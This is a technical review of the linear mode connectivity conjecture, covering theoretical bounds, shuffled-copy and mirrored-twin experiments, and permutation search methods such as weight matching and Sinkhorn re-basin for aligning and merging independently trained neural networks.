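With a single hidden layer, this improves on the result of Entezari and colleagues because the required width grows as $\varepsilon^{-d}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{-(2d+4)}$. For ten inputs, halving the error takes about a thousand times the width instead of 17 million. In deeper networks, the hidden layers can all have the same width, as long as it is at least the largest of the $\tilde m_\ell$. This is because Ferbach and colleagues group neurons that behave almost identically and count each group once, so extra width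 in one layer doesn't add dimensions to the next.

They prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable for this kind of matching. If the incoming weights and the layer's inputs both spread over all $n$ dimensions, the best permutation of $m$ neurons leaves an average squared mismatch of at least a constant times $m^{-2/n}$. This limits how closely the neurons can match, but a barrier can be low without a close match. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2025) found that the permutations from weight matching connect trained networks without significantly reducing the distance between their weights. The proofs explain connectivity by making two networks nearly equal, but the networks in these experiments were connected while still far apart. This is probably the most serious reason to doubt that the theorems describe the mechanism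 in practice.

Training may, however, reduce the number of dimensions that matter. If a task depends on a few features of the input, the weights may vary mainly along a few directions. Ferbach and colleagues model this with Gaussian weights that vary mostly along $k$ of the $\tilde m_{\ell-1}$ directions. The exponent in the required width then falls to $k$, until the width is so large that the small variation in the other directions starts to matter. If $k$ is a fixed fraction of $\tilde m_{\ell-1}$, the widths still grow exponentially from layer to layer, but more slowly. If we also assume, roughly, that the errors don't concentrate along the directions in which the weights vary most, $k$ can stay fixed and the widths no longer need to grow from layer to layer. This plausibly explains why trained networks connect more easily than random ones, but both the low dimension and the independence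 are assumptions about what training does.

They tested the account on MLPs with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on MNIST with SGD at learning rates from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$. For a matrix $S$ that records how the weights or activations vary, they measured the approximate dimension

$$\dim(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(S^2)},$$

which equals $k$ when the variation is spread equally over $k$ directions. Higher dimensions tended to go with higher barriers, and a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar correlation. The pattern was less clear at the highest learning rate. It was also less clear with the Adam optimizer, and they didn't report those results. The experiments support the idea that dimension matters without testing whether the neurons are independent.

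### A student that splits its teacher's neurons

Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, study a simpler problem in which they can describe every perfect solution. A "teacher" network with $M$ neurons produces the correct answers, and a "student" with $m$ neurons has to reproduce them. The teacher is

$$f^*(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sigma(x_j),$$

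where $\sigma$ is ReLU and each neuron reads one coordinate of the input. By symmetry, any set of $M$ perpendicular directions would do as well. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in $d \ge M$ dimensions. The student computes $\sum_i \sigma(w_i \cdot x)$, so all its outgoing weights are fixed at 1.

Lin and colleagues showed earlier that a perfect student can only split the teacher's neurons into pieces. Each student neuron is either zero or a positive multiple of one teacher neuron, and the multipliers for each teacher neuron sum to 1. For example, one student might split the first teacher neuron into pieces of 0.3 and 0.7, while another leaves it whole and splits the second. If two students have pieces of the same teacher neurons in the same order, every blend of them is also a perfect student, because the multipliers still sum to 1. Aligning two students therefore means pairing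 pieces of the same teacher neuron.

This isn't always possible, because the students may have split the teacher differently. Zhan and colleagues assume that SGD gives every teacher neuron one piece, assigns the remaining $m-M$ pieces to teacher neurons at random, and leaves no neuron at zero. They also assume that the sizes of the pieces are uniformly random, subject to summing to 1. Their result is weaker than the mean-field theorem in that they checked these assumptions against simulations but didn't derive them from the training dynamics.

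When $m=M$, each student has exactly one piece per teacher neuron, and the two align perfectly. Slightly wider students each have a few extra pieces, which they are likely to assign to different teacher neurons. These random differences even out as the students get much wider, and Zhan and colleagues prove that the expected share of matched pieces approaches 1 as $m$ grows with $M$ fixed. They put the lowest share at $m=2M$ when both are large.

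That location seems slightly off. For large $M$, the number of extra pieces of each teacher neuron is approximately Poisson with mean $m/M - 1$. Under this approximation, the share of pieces that match is lowest near $m = 2.3M$, at 73.5%, which is only slightly below the 73.8% at $2M$.

The barrier moves in the opposite direction to the matched share. It falls as $m$ approaches $M$, rises to a peak that Zhan and colleagues place at $2M$, and then falls towards zero. They call this double descent, after a similar pattern in the test error of networks of increasing size. This pattern could explain the peak that Entezari and colleagues measured. The description of perfect students applies only when $m \ge M$, so it doesn't explain the first descent.

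For large widths, their Theorem 6 gives a barrier of $O(m^{-1/2})$ after alignment. The alignment algorithm sorts the pieces by size and matches the largest first, so that the unmatched pieces are small. The proof also assumes, as an approximation, that the matched pieces make up the same share of every teacher neuron in both students.

A rough count shows where the rate comes from. Each teacher neuron has about $m/M$ pieces, and the two students' counts differ by about $\sqrt{m/M}$ by chance. An average piece has size $M/m$, so the unmatched pieces make up about $\sqrt{M/m}$ of each teacher neuron. For fixed $M$, the error in the blended output is therefore at most of order $m^{-1/2}$. The loss is the square of this error, so the barrier should fall at least as fast as $1/m$, and the true rate is probably faster than the theorem's.

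Even at the cautious rate, quadrupling the width halves the bound. This rate doesn't depend on the input dimension $d$, because the student's neurons all lie along the same $M$ directions. This fits Ferbach and colleagues' idea that the effective dimension of the weights matters more than the nominal one. The number of teacher neurons still matters, because on a task with so many features that $M$ is close to half the network's width, the student would be near the peak of the barrier.

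Zhan and colleagues also observed that raising the learning rate causes a sharp transition in the sparsity of the trained students, meaning how many of their neurons are zero, and they studied how this sparsity affects the barrier. In their model, sparsity can be expected to lower the barrier. When an active neuron is paired with a zero neuron, the blended neuron outputs $\sigma(\alpha w\cdot x) = \alpha\,\sigma(w \cdot x)$, which is the active neuron's output scaled by its share of the blend. If at least half the neurons in each student are zero, pairing every active neuron with a zero neuron removes the barrier completely. This works only because the outgoing weights are fixed. In an ordinary network, if the partner's incoming and outgoing weights were both zero, the blended neuron's contribution would be scaled by $\alpha^2$ instead of $\alpha$.

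Their experiments on synthetic data and MNIST agreed with the predictions, and more complex architectures showed a similar trend.

### A 2026 bound for curved paths

A more recent theorem makes fewer assumptions about training, but it bounds the barrier along the best continuous path, which need not be straight. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, considers networks with $n$ inputs and one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Each neuron's incoming weight vector has length at most 1, and the loss penalizes large outgoing weights. For near-optimal networks with $n \ge 2$, this barrier is $O(m^{-1/(n+1)})$. With ten inputs, halving this bound requires a network about 2,000 times as wide.

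The path first concentrates one network's computation in some of its neurons, which frees the others. It then builds a good small network from the free neurons and transfers the output to it. The same steps starting from the other network lead to the same point, so the two paths join. Like the earlier bent path through a spare neuron, this path can reorder neurons along the way, so it needs no alignment beforehand. Baturin states that the theorem doesn't identify permutations or establish linear connectivity. The theorem therefore isn't evidence for the conjecture and belongs with the curved-path results of Freeman and Bruna, whose argument it adapts.

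### Which form of the conjecture the theorems reach

As stated, the theorems about straight lines establish only weak connectivity. For networks with one hidden layer, however, the mean-field argument gives strong connectivity, apart from the occasional atypical run. If we draw one reference sample of $N$ neurons from $\rho_T$ and align every trained network to it, the aligned networks are close to the reference and hence to each other. Each permutation depends only on the network it reorders, as strong connectivity requires.

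The same argument covers averages of more than two networks. If several networks all have incoming weights close to the reference, any weighted average of them does too, and its output is close to the same average of their outputs. With a convex loss, the aligned networks therefore lie in an approximately convex low-loss region, as in the strongest reading of the conjecture. If training adds no extra noise, neurons that start close together also stay close for any fixed training time, so a permutation chosen at initialization would keep working throughout that time. This would also give simultaneous weak connectivity.

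The formal Conjecture 1 fares worse, because it implies that most pairs of wide networks connect without any reordering. This is false in the teacher-student model at large widths. Take $M=2$ and suppose each student splits both teacher neurons into $m/2$ equal pieces, in random order. About half the positions then pair pieces of the same teacher neuron, and the other half pair pieces of different ones. For large $m$, the midpoint of the unaligned students computes

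$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(x_1) + \sigma(x_2) + \sigma(x_1+x_2)\big]$$

instead of $\sigma(x_1)+\sigma(x_2)$. If $x_1 = c$ and $x_2=-c$ with $c > 0$, the output is $c/2$ when it should be $c$. The width $m$ has dropped out of the formula, so making the students wider doesn't remove this barrier, whereas aligning them does.

None of these theorems covers a deep network after realistic training. Ferbach and colleagues' result for deep networks comes closest in architecture, but they leave open whether the neurons in each layer stay independent during training. They suggest mean-field theories of deep networks as a possible way to answer this.

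Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, take a different route, with a theorem about deep ReLU networks that already satisfy two conditions. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the outputs of a layer in two networks, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ the next layer's weights. The first condition, commutativity, is

$$W_A h_A + W_B h_B = W_A h_B + W_B h_A.$$

If the blended network's layer outputs $\alpha h_A + (1-\alpha)h_B$, this condition makes the cross terms in the next layer combine so that

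$$\big(\alpha W_A + (1-\alpha)W_B\big)\big(\alpha h_A + (1-\alpha)h_B\big) = \alpha W_A h_A + (1-\alpha) W_B h_B.$$

The second condition, weak additivity, is that applying ReLU to this blend gives the blend of the two ReLU outputs. Together, the two conditions carry the blend through every layer to the output, even if the two networks' weights are not close. Zhou and colleagues verified the conditions by measuring trained networks, so their theorem explains how connectivity can arise in a deep network but doesn't show that SGD produces it.

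## Indirect tests with reordered and mirrored copies of one network

No theorem covers deep networks after ordinary training, so the case for the conjecture in these networks rests on experiments. A direct test would search for a permutation that removes the barrier, but in 2021 Entezari and colleagues had no search method that worked on deep networks, so they designed a test that didn't require finding the permutation.

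### Shuffled copies of one network

Entezari et al. compared two kinds of network pairs. In the "real world" pairs, the two networks come from separate training runs. In the "our model" pairs, both are random reorderings of a single trained network, so they differ only in neuron order. If the two kinds of pairs behave alike, this suggests that neuron order is also the main difference between separately trained networks. Since SGD is equally likely to reach any ordering of a solution, the test in effect checks whether a new random seed affects the barrier in any way besides changing the neuron order.

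Entezari and colleagues compared barriers before any reordering and after a limited search. Comparing the barriers that remain after the best possible reordering would have been ideal, but they had no reliable way to search for it. They trained more than 3,000 networks of four kinds: MLPs, shallow convolutional networks (CNNs), VGGs and ResNets. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes).

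### How width and depth change the barrier

The table gives all the barriers they measured between separately trained networks before any reordering, including the few from the first section. Barriers are in classification error on the training data. The MLP has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, and the shallow CNN has two convolutional layers of the same width.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
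|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.017 | 0.317 | 0.486 | 0.797 |
| Shallow CNN | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.310 | 0.486 |
| VGG-16 | 0.896 | 0.879 | 0.898 | 0.989 |
| ResNet18 | 0.885 | 0.844 | 0.897 | 0.990 |

Averaging the weights of two VGGs or two ResNets produces a network that does little better than random guessing, which has an error of 0.9 with ten classes and 0.99 with a hundred.

In the shallow networks, the barrier is higher for harder tasks, meaning those with higher test error. The deep networks don't follow this pattern. VGG-16 misclassifies 0.7% of MNIST test digits, compared with 1.6% for the MLP, but its barrier is about fifty times as high.

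Entezari and colleagues then varied the width, from 8 to 32,768 neurons for the MLP and from 8 to 1,024 channels for the shallow CNN. The barrier rose with width, peaked at about the size a network needed to fit its training data, and then fell. The fall began at smaller widths on MNIST and SVHN than on the CIFAR sets. They compared this rise and fall to double descent. Because they measured the peak before any alignment, the double descent that Zhan, Li and Wu derived for aligned students is at best a partial explanation. Adding noise to as many as 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels raised the MLP's barrier slightly without changing the shape of the curve.

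Depth had the opposite effect from large widths. With the width fixed at 1,024, the barrier rose quickly as the MLP grew from one to eight layers and the CNN from two to eight. VGGs with 11 to 19 layers and ResNets with 18 to 50 had barriers near the maximum at every depth. Widening VGG-16 and ResNet18 made no difference, but a barrier this close to the maximum could hide a real effect of width.

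Barriers between shuffled copies of a single network closely matched these patterns. They rose and then fell as width increased, rose with depth, and were near the maximum for VGGs and ResNets. Entezari and colleagues called the similarity surprising and took it as strong evidence for the conjecture.

The comparison also helps explain why the barrier falls at large widths. Shuffled copies compute the same function at every width, so the fall in their barrier can't be due to the networks becoming more alike. Greater width must instead make a mismatch in neuron order less harmful. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* cites a 2026 explanation along these lines, in which the weights of one very wide network have little effect on the features of the other. The averaged network would then behave much like an ensemble, which averages the networks' outputs.

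### Simulated annealing

For the comparison after a search, Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing, a general method for problems with too many combinations to check. At each step it swaps some neurons at random and measures the error of the averaged network. It keeps swaps that lower the error and sometimes keeps ones that raise it, so that it doesn't get stuck early on. It keeps these harmful swaps less often as a setting called the "temperature" falls during the search.

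Entezari et al. first tried to lower the barriers between all ten pairs of five networks by searching for one neuron ordering for each network. This barely helped. Searching over only two networks and reordering one of them worked much better, especially on MNIST and SVHN. On MNIST they reported zero barriers for MLPs with one hidden layer at every width, and for MLPs with two and four layers at width 1,024. Some of these zeros may be approximate. In a separate test of search length, the barrier for an MLP with 16 neurons fell from 0.470 after 10 steps to 0.105 after 10,000 and 0.055 after 50,000. The barrier was still falling at that point, but they stopped because 50,000 steps took almost three hours on a GPU.

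The search was much less successful on deeper networks, and for VGGs and ResNets it found no permutation that lowered the barrier, even between shuffled copies.

Success with five networks would have supported strong connectivity. The poor result isn't evidence against strong connectivity, because the search also barely helped with five shuffled copies of one network, which are strongly connected by construction. The positive results came from pairs of networks, so they support only weak connectivity. Sharma and colleagues reached the same conclusion about all the evidence before their own.

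After the search, separate networks and shuffled copies still had similar barriers, which were low on MNIST and high in deep networks. Entezari and colleagues counted this as further support for their conjecture.

### Why similar barriers aren't enough

Ainsworth and colleagues pointed out that the same results would appear if the conjecture were false. Suppose trained networks fall into two classes, and no permutation connects a network in one class to a network in the other. Two shuffled copies from the same class have a barrier because their neurons are in different orders. Two networks from different classes have a barrier for this reason and also because no permutation connects them, but the second reason may not make the barrier noticeably higher. For VGGs and ResNets it hardly could, since the difference in neuron order alone already reduces the averaged network's accuracy to chance.

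This objection is correct, and it means the VGG and ResNet comparisons provide nearly no evidence. It applies less to shallow networks, whose barriers are often far below the ceiling. If separate training runs led to very different solutions, one might expect their barriers to exceed those of shuffled copies for at least some widths or datasets. They didn't, which is evidence for the conjecture, but only modest evidence, because networks with quite different neurons could have the same barrier. A mismatch wouldn't have refuted the informal conjecture either, since the conjecture doesn't imply any particular barrier before reordering.

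The test shows that neuron order alone can produce barriers as high as those between separately trained networks, and that these barriers vary with width and depth in the same way. A high barrier before alignment is therefore no reason to think that two networks have learned different things.

The weight matching algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues, a better search method than simulated annealing, exactly recovered a known random shuffle in a handful of trials. It still left a barrier between separately trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks of standard width. The two kinds of pairs looked alike under simulated annealing but probably differ under weight matching, which suggests that their similarity after annealing came partly from the weakness of the search. This difference doesn't refute the conjecture, because exact copies are easier to match than neurons that only resemble each other.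 Later alignment methods also did connect deep networks, though at first only with layer normalization and at 16 to 32 times the usual width, according to *BUMP* (2026).

### A prediction about mirrored images

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, tested a consequence of the conjecture. Their argument concerns CNNs, whose layers slide small patches of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a map of its responses, called a channel. Reordering the neurons of a CNN means reordering its channels, while the pixels stay where they are.

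Suppose a CNN trains on photographs whose mirror images are just as likely to appear as the originals, which developers usually ensure by flipping training images at random. A twin network starts with every filter mirrored and trains on the mirror image of every picture, in the same order. Each training step changes the twin in the mirrored way, so it ends with mirrored copies of the original's filters. Its starting weights and training pictures were as likely as the original's, so the twin is an ordinary SGD solution. If the conjecture holds, some reordering of the twin's channels should remove the barrier between the two networks.

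If the reordered filters also match closely, then in each layer $j$

$$\tau(\psi_j) \approx P_j\,\psi_j\,P_{j-1}^\top,$$

where $\psi_j$ is the layer's set of filters, $\tau$ mirrors each filter, and $P_j$ and $P_{j-1}$ reorder the layer's output and input channels. Mirroring all the filters in a layer then does almost the same thing as reordering them. Bökman and Kahl add the plausible assumption that applying the same reordering twice restores the original order. Each filter in the first layer is then either nearly symmetric or has a mirrored partner. Such a network is equivariant layer by layer: mirroring the input image mirrors the maps in each layer and reorders them, but does nothing else. They conjecture that most CNNs trained on such images are close to this.

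The argument relies on how Entezari and colleagues phrased their conjecture. Their version covers a network and its twin because both will usually lie in the set $S$. A claim about most pairs of networks wouldn't cover them, because the two are not independent. The conjecture implies only that the barrier is low, not that the filters match closely. Bökman and Kahl avoid this problem in their experiments by measuring the barrier between a network and its aligned twin.

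The prediction doesn't hold automatically, even for a network that treats mirrored images alike. Bökman and Kahl give the example of pictures that each contain a shape and its mirror image. A network could classify all of them correctly by detecting the shape in only one orientation. Its mirrored copy would detect only the other orientation, and no reordering of channels turns one detector into the other. Training on randomly flipped images doesn't guarantee the prediction either. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) notes that earlier theoretical work found equivariance in ensembles of networks trained this way, but not in individual networks.

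### Merging a network with its mirror image

Bökman and Kahl trained several types of VGG11 network on CIFAR-10, up to 24 of each. They aligned pairs by matching channels that respond alike to the same images, averaged the weights, and rescaled each channel to restore the variation that averaging removes. They measured the barrier as the accuracy lost at the midpoint divided by the two networks' average accuracy.

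| Type of VGG11 | Merged with its mirrored twin | Merged with a separately trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained with random flips | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Also penalized when its outputs differ between an image and its mirror image | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Built to be equivariant in every layer | 0.1% | 6.6% |

Ordinary networks were only slightly easier to merge with their twins than with each other. With the penalty, the barrier between a network and its twin nearly disappeared, and the first-layer filters were visibly either symmetric or in mirrored pairs.

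The networks in the last row satisfy the prediction by design, so their barrier of 0.1% reflects only imperfect matching. Yet two of them trained separately had a higher barrier between them than two ordinary networks did. A network can therefore be almost perfectly mirror-symmetric and still be hard to connect to another one. Bökman and Kahl rightly call their conjecture a weaker version of the original. A clear failure of the prediction would count against the original conjecture, but its success adds only a little support.

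The gap was wider for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Merging a network with its mirrored twin lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points with a recent training recipe and 2.9 with an older one. Bökman and Kahl cite a 20-point loss, measured by Keller Jordan and colleagues, for merging two separately trained ResNet50s. The two studies used different networks, but the difference is large enough that twins are probably much easier to merge. With a penalty like the one used for VGG11, the accuracy barrier fell to 0.5%. Most of the remainder seems to come from the images' even width of 224 pixels, which makes layers that skip every other position treat left and right differently. With images 225 pixels wide, the barrier was below 0.01%.

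Four ResNet50s trained by self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, fit the prediction less well. Their barriers ranged from 8% to 17%, which Bökman and Kahl found curious because their training also included random flips. Three of the four gave more similar outputs for an image and its mirror image than the supervised networks did, so a lack of symmetry in their outputs doesn't explain the higher barriers. The matching method may have failed on these networks, or they may be less symmetric internally.

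The results with the penalty can be explained without the Entezari conjecture. If mirroring an image never changes a network's output, the network and its twin compute the same function. If the weights are also "identifiable", meaning that only known symmetries such as reordering leave the function unchanged, the twin must be a reordered copy of the original. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a general theorem in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. The theorem applies to MLPs with some smooth activation functions, including the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), but it is not known whether deep ReLU networks are identifiable in the required sense. Networks trained only with random flips are less exactly symmetric, so their results are more relevant to the conjecture. For VGG11, those are the results with the small difference.

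One obstacle for ReLU is the identity $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x) = x$, which was the basis of the two-neuron network in the first section. It lets a pair of neurons pass a signal through a layer unchanged, so the layer can be part of a mirror-symmetric computation without containing mirrored filters. Shahverdi and colleagues saw this in small MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for breaking mirror symmetry. They fitted a linear map to predict the first layer's response to a mirrored image from its response to the original. With tanh, the typical error was 3% for autoencoders and 8% for classifiers. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same identity, the errors were 40% and 19%, and many filters in the autoencoders had negated copies instead of mirrored ones.

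## Searching for the permutation that removes the barrier

Simulated annealing, which tries random swaps, found no useful reordering for VGGs and ResNets. Ainsworth and colleagues instead tried to work out which neuron in one network corresponds to which neuron in the other. Of the three methods they proposed, one compares the neurons' responses, one compares their weights, and one trains the permutation directly on the loss. All three reorder network B and leave network A unchanged.

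### Matching neurons by their responses

Activation matching assumes that two networks trained on the same task learn similar features, so that corresponding neurons respond alike to the same inputs. Run both networks on the same $n$ training examples and record the responses of one layer. For a layer of $d$ neurons, this gives two tables, $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each example. The best permutation brings the rows of $Z_B$ as close as possible to those of $Z_A$:

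$$P = \arg\min_{P} \lVert Z_A - P Z_B\rVert^2 = \arg\max_{P}\ \langle P,\ Z_A Z_B^\top\rangle.$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds the results. The two forms agree because reordering the rows of $Z_B$ doesn't change their total size. Entry $(i,j)$ of $Z_A Z_B^\top$ measures how similar neuron $i$ of A is to neuron $j$ of B, and a permutation's score is the sum of the similarities of the neurons it pairs.

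This is a linear assignment problem, like giving each of $d$ workers one of $d$ jobs so that the total benefit is as large as possible. Suppose a layer has three neurons with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| A2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| A3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

If we always take the largest remaining entry, we pair A1 with B1 (9), then A3 with B2 (5), which leaves A2 with B3 (1), for a total of 15. The best assignment pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 20, even though it doesn't use the largest entry. With three neurons, we can check all six permutations by hand. For large layers, the Hungarian algorithm finds the exact optimum in time that grows roughly as $d^3$, without checking all $d!$ permutations.

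Activation matching pairs the neurons in each layer independently of the other layers, so it needs only one pass over the data and one assignment problem per layer.

### Matching neurons by their weights

Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the permutation $\pi$ that brings the weights of B closest to those of A. Reordering doesn't change the length of $\theta_B$, so minimizing the distance is the same as maximizing the dot product $\theta_A \cdot \pi(\theta_B)$. For a network with two hidden layers, leaving out the biases, this is

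$$\langle W_1^A,\ P_1 W_1^B\rangle + \langle W_2^A,\ P_2 W_2^B P_1^\top\rangle + \langle W_3^A,\ W_3^B P_2^\top\rangle.$$

The middle term contains both $P_1$ and $P_2$ because the second table of weights connects the two hidden layers, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of the other. With one hidden layer, this term is absent and the problem is an ordinary assignment problem. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers, meaning that no known fast algorithm solves every case. They also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best score, under the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

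They therefore settled for an approximation called coordinate descent. It starts with every layer in its original order, picks a layer $\ell$ at random, holds the other layers fixed, and solves

$$P_\ell \leftarrow \arg\max_{P}\ \Big\langle P,\ W_\ell^A P_{\ell-1} (W_\ell^B)^\top + (W_{\ell+1}^A)^\top P_{\ell+1} W_{\ell+1}^B \Big\rangle.$$

The first part of the sum compares the neurons' incoming weights and the second compares their outgoing weights. With the neighbouring layers fixed, this is again an assignment problem. The algorithm goes through the layers repeatedly until none changes. It must stop eventually, because the score never falls and there are finitely many permutations. But it can stop even when reordering two layers together would raise the score.

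Earlier methods made only one pass. Singh and Jaggi, in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (2020), went from input to output and, in the version that uses weights, compared only incoming ones. Ainsworth and colleagues give a small example in which this fails. Two networks each pass a number $x$ through two layers of two neurons, without an activation function, and each neuron in the first layer connects only to its counterpart in the second. With their small constant set to 0.1, the weights are:

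| Network | Into the first layer | From the first layer to the second | Into the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1.1 | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 | $x$ |
| B | 1 and 1.1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | $1.1x$ |

Network A sends its signal through the first neuron of each layer, and B sends it through the second. Their first layers are identical, so a method that compares only incoming weights keeps the neurons there in their original order (a score of 2.21, against 2.20 for a swap). It then keeps the order in the second layer too, and the averaged network computes about $0.55x$.

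Coordinate descent may also keep the first layer's order at first. At the second layer, it swaps the neurons because this makes the output weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ match. The swap rearranges the middle weights, so when coordinate descent returns to the first layer, swapping the neurons there improves the match too. After both swaps, the averaged network computes $1.05x$, halfway between the two originals.

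The repeated passes matter in practice. Merging two ResNet50 classifiers trained on ImageNet gave a network with 51.01% accuracy when weight matching ran to convergence, but about 7% when it stopped after one pass. Singh and Jaggi's method gave 1.38%. The two methods were nearly equal on an easier case, a pair of VGG11 networks that Singh and Jaggi had trained on CIFAR-10. Weight matching gave 86.57% there, and their older method gave 85.98%.

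Activation matching was less novel. Tatro and colleagues had proposed an almost identical procedure in 2020 but used it to find better curved paths, whereas Ainsworth and colleagues tested the straight line.

### Training the permutation on the loss

Neither of these methods checks whether the averaged network works. The third one does, by searching for the permutation that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint:

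$$\min_{\pi}\ L\Big(\tfrac12\big(\theta_A + \pi(\theta_B)\big)\Big).$$

One can't apply gradient descent to this directly, because a permutation can't change by a small amount. Ainsworth and colleagues got around this with a straight-through estimator, a standard trick for training through a step that has no useful gradient. They introduced a set of freely adjustable weights $\tilde\theta$ to guide the choice of permutation. Each training step then does the following:

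1. Use weight matching to find the reordered copy $\pi(\theta_B)$ that is closest to $\tilde\theta$.
2. Average this copy with $\theta_A$ and compute the loss of the result on a batch of data.
3. Compute how the loss would change if the weights of $\pi(\theta_B)$ could move freely, and move $\tilde\theta$ in the direction that lowers it.

The averaged network always uses a true reordering of B. The free weights $\tilde\theta$ change gradually until a different reordering becomes the closest to them, and the permutation then switches to that one. Ainsworth and colleagues started $\tilde\theta$ at $\theta_A$, so the first permutation was the one weight matching would give. This worked better than a random start.

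This method found the best permutations of the three, but it requires a full training run. Weight matching was far faster, taking 3 seconds for an MLP and 33 seconds for a ResNet50. The improvement over weight matching was fairly small, which surprised the researchers because weight matching uses no information about the task.

They also tried a way of using the loss that required less computation, but it failed. If the landscape were convex after reordering, the loss should fall as one moves from A toward the right copy of B. They therefore chose the copy with the steepest initial descent. The loss dipped at first but then rose to a high barrier, so the slope at A is evidently a poor predictor of the loss along the rest of the line.

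### Which networks they connected

Ainsworth and colleagues trained MLPs with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST, using Adam. All three methods removed the barrier, though activation matching did slightly worse than the others. After weight matching or straight-through training, the test loss was lower in the middle of the line than at its ends. Entezari and colleagues had already reported zero barriers for some MLPs on MNIST, so the larger advance was on deep networks.

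*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth and colleagues) trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at several widths and aligned each pair of networks with weight matching. A clear barrier remained at standard width, but it shrank as the networks got wider and reached zero at 32 times the width, or about a thousand times as many weights. This was the first zero barrier between two independently trained ResNets. The barrier for VGG-16 also fell with width, but the 8× version didn't fit in memory. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou and colleagues) later used the same 32× ResNet-20 networks to get connected pairs for its measurements.

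Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced the standard batch normalization in these networks with layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs separately for each example. Batch normalization uses averages stored during training, which no longer match the layer's outputs once the weights have been averaged.

The ResNet50s on ImageNet had standard width and kept batch normalization, so Ainsworth and colleagues recomputed the stored averages after merging. Keller Jordan and colleagues, whose REPAIR method makes a more general correction of this kind, had suggested this. Weight matching lowered the loss barrier by 67% compared with averaging without alignment. The midpoint accuracy of 51.01% was far better than near-random guessing, but an ordinary ResNet50 gets about 76%, so the networks were not connected. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that wider networks would do better, but didn't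 test this on ImageNet.

These results concern pairs of networks, so they support only the weak form of the conjecture. They are much better evidence than the comparison with shuffled copies because they include actual permutations that remove the barrier. The main reservation is the width of the networks, particularly since Ito and colleagues later found that ResNets at 32× width come close to connecting without any alignment.

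### Where the methods fail

Ainsworth and colleagues listed the failures they knew of:

- networks that are too narrow
- networks in the early stages of training
- VGGs trained on MNIST
- MLPs trained on MNIST with SGD at too low a learning rate, or with Adam at too high a one
- ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design

Many of ConvNeXt's layers process each channel separately, which ties the order of channels in one layer to the order in the next. This leaves few permutations to choose from, so any search method is less likely to find one that removes the barrier. The failures of VGG on MNIST are harder to explain, since the task is easy and VGGs did better on CIFAR-10. The results also depend on the learning rate, which is another sign that the training recipe matters.

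Weight matching fails early in training, apparently because it misses good permutations that already exist. Ainsworth and colleagues took this failure to mean that connectivity emerges during training. But in 2022, Benzing and colleagues applied a permutation found at the end of training to the earlier weights and found that it connected the networks even at initialization. In every case Sharma and colleagues tried, a single permutation, usually computed at the end of training, connected the two runs throughout.

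Sharma and colleagues also found that activation matching could identify such a permutation earlier in training than weight matching could. This may be because the weights at that stage are still mostly their random starting values, which are a poor guide to what each neuron will come to do, while the neurons' responses already reflect some of what the network has learned.

Weight matching also fails on some pairs that one might expect to be easy. Kwok and colleagues found that it didn't lower the barriers between their pairs of networks whose starting weights were the same apart from a tiny change. For ViT, an image transformer, and BERT, a text transformer, it returned only the identity permutation, which leaves every neuron in place. In the ResNets it moved some neurons, and barriers tended to be lower where it moved fewer, but the correlation was weak.

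The shared starting weights may keep each neuron closest to its original counterpart even after the two have come to do different things, in which case weight matching would measure the wrong kind of similarity. Or the networks may differ in ways that no reordering can fix. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Later search methods

Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, replaced each permutation matrix with a soft one, whose entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 as long as every row and column sums to 1. The Sinkhorn procedure produces such a matrix from any table of numbers $X$ by computing $\exp(X/\tau)$ for each entry, then alternately rescaling the rows and the columns until both sum to 1. A small $\tau$ pushes the result towards a true permutation. Every step is smooth, so gradient descent can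 adjust the tables for all the layers at once and for any differentiable objective.

They tried three objectives: the distance between the weights, the loss at the midpoint, and the loss at a random point on the line, redrawn at every step. They compared these with the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues on MLPs with two hidden layers, using 50 pairs for each task. The table gives the average loss barriers for the two image tasks.

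| Method | Uses data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | No | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| Weight matching | No | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Sinkhorn, weight distance | No | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Straight-through estimator | Yes | 0.01 | 0.15 |
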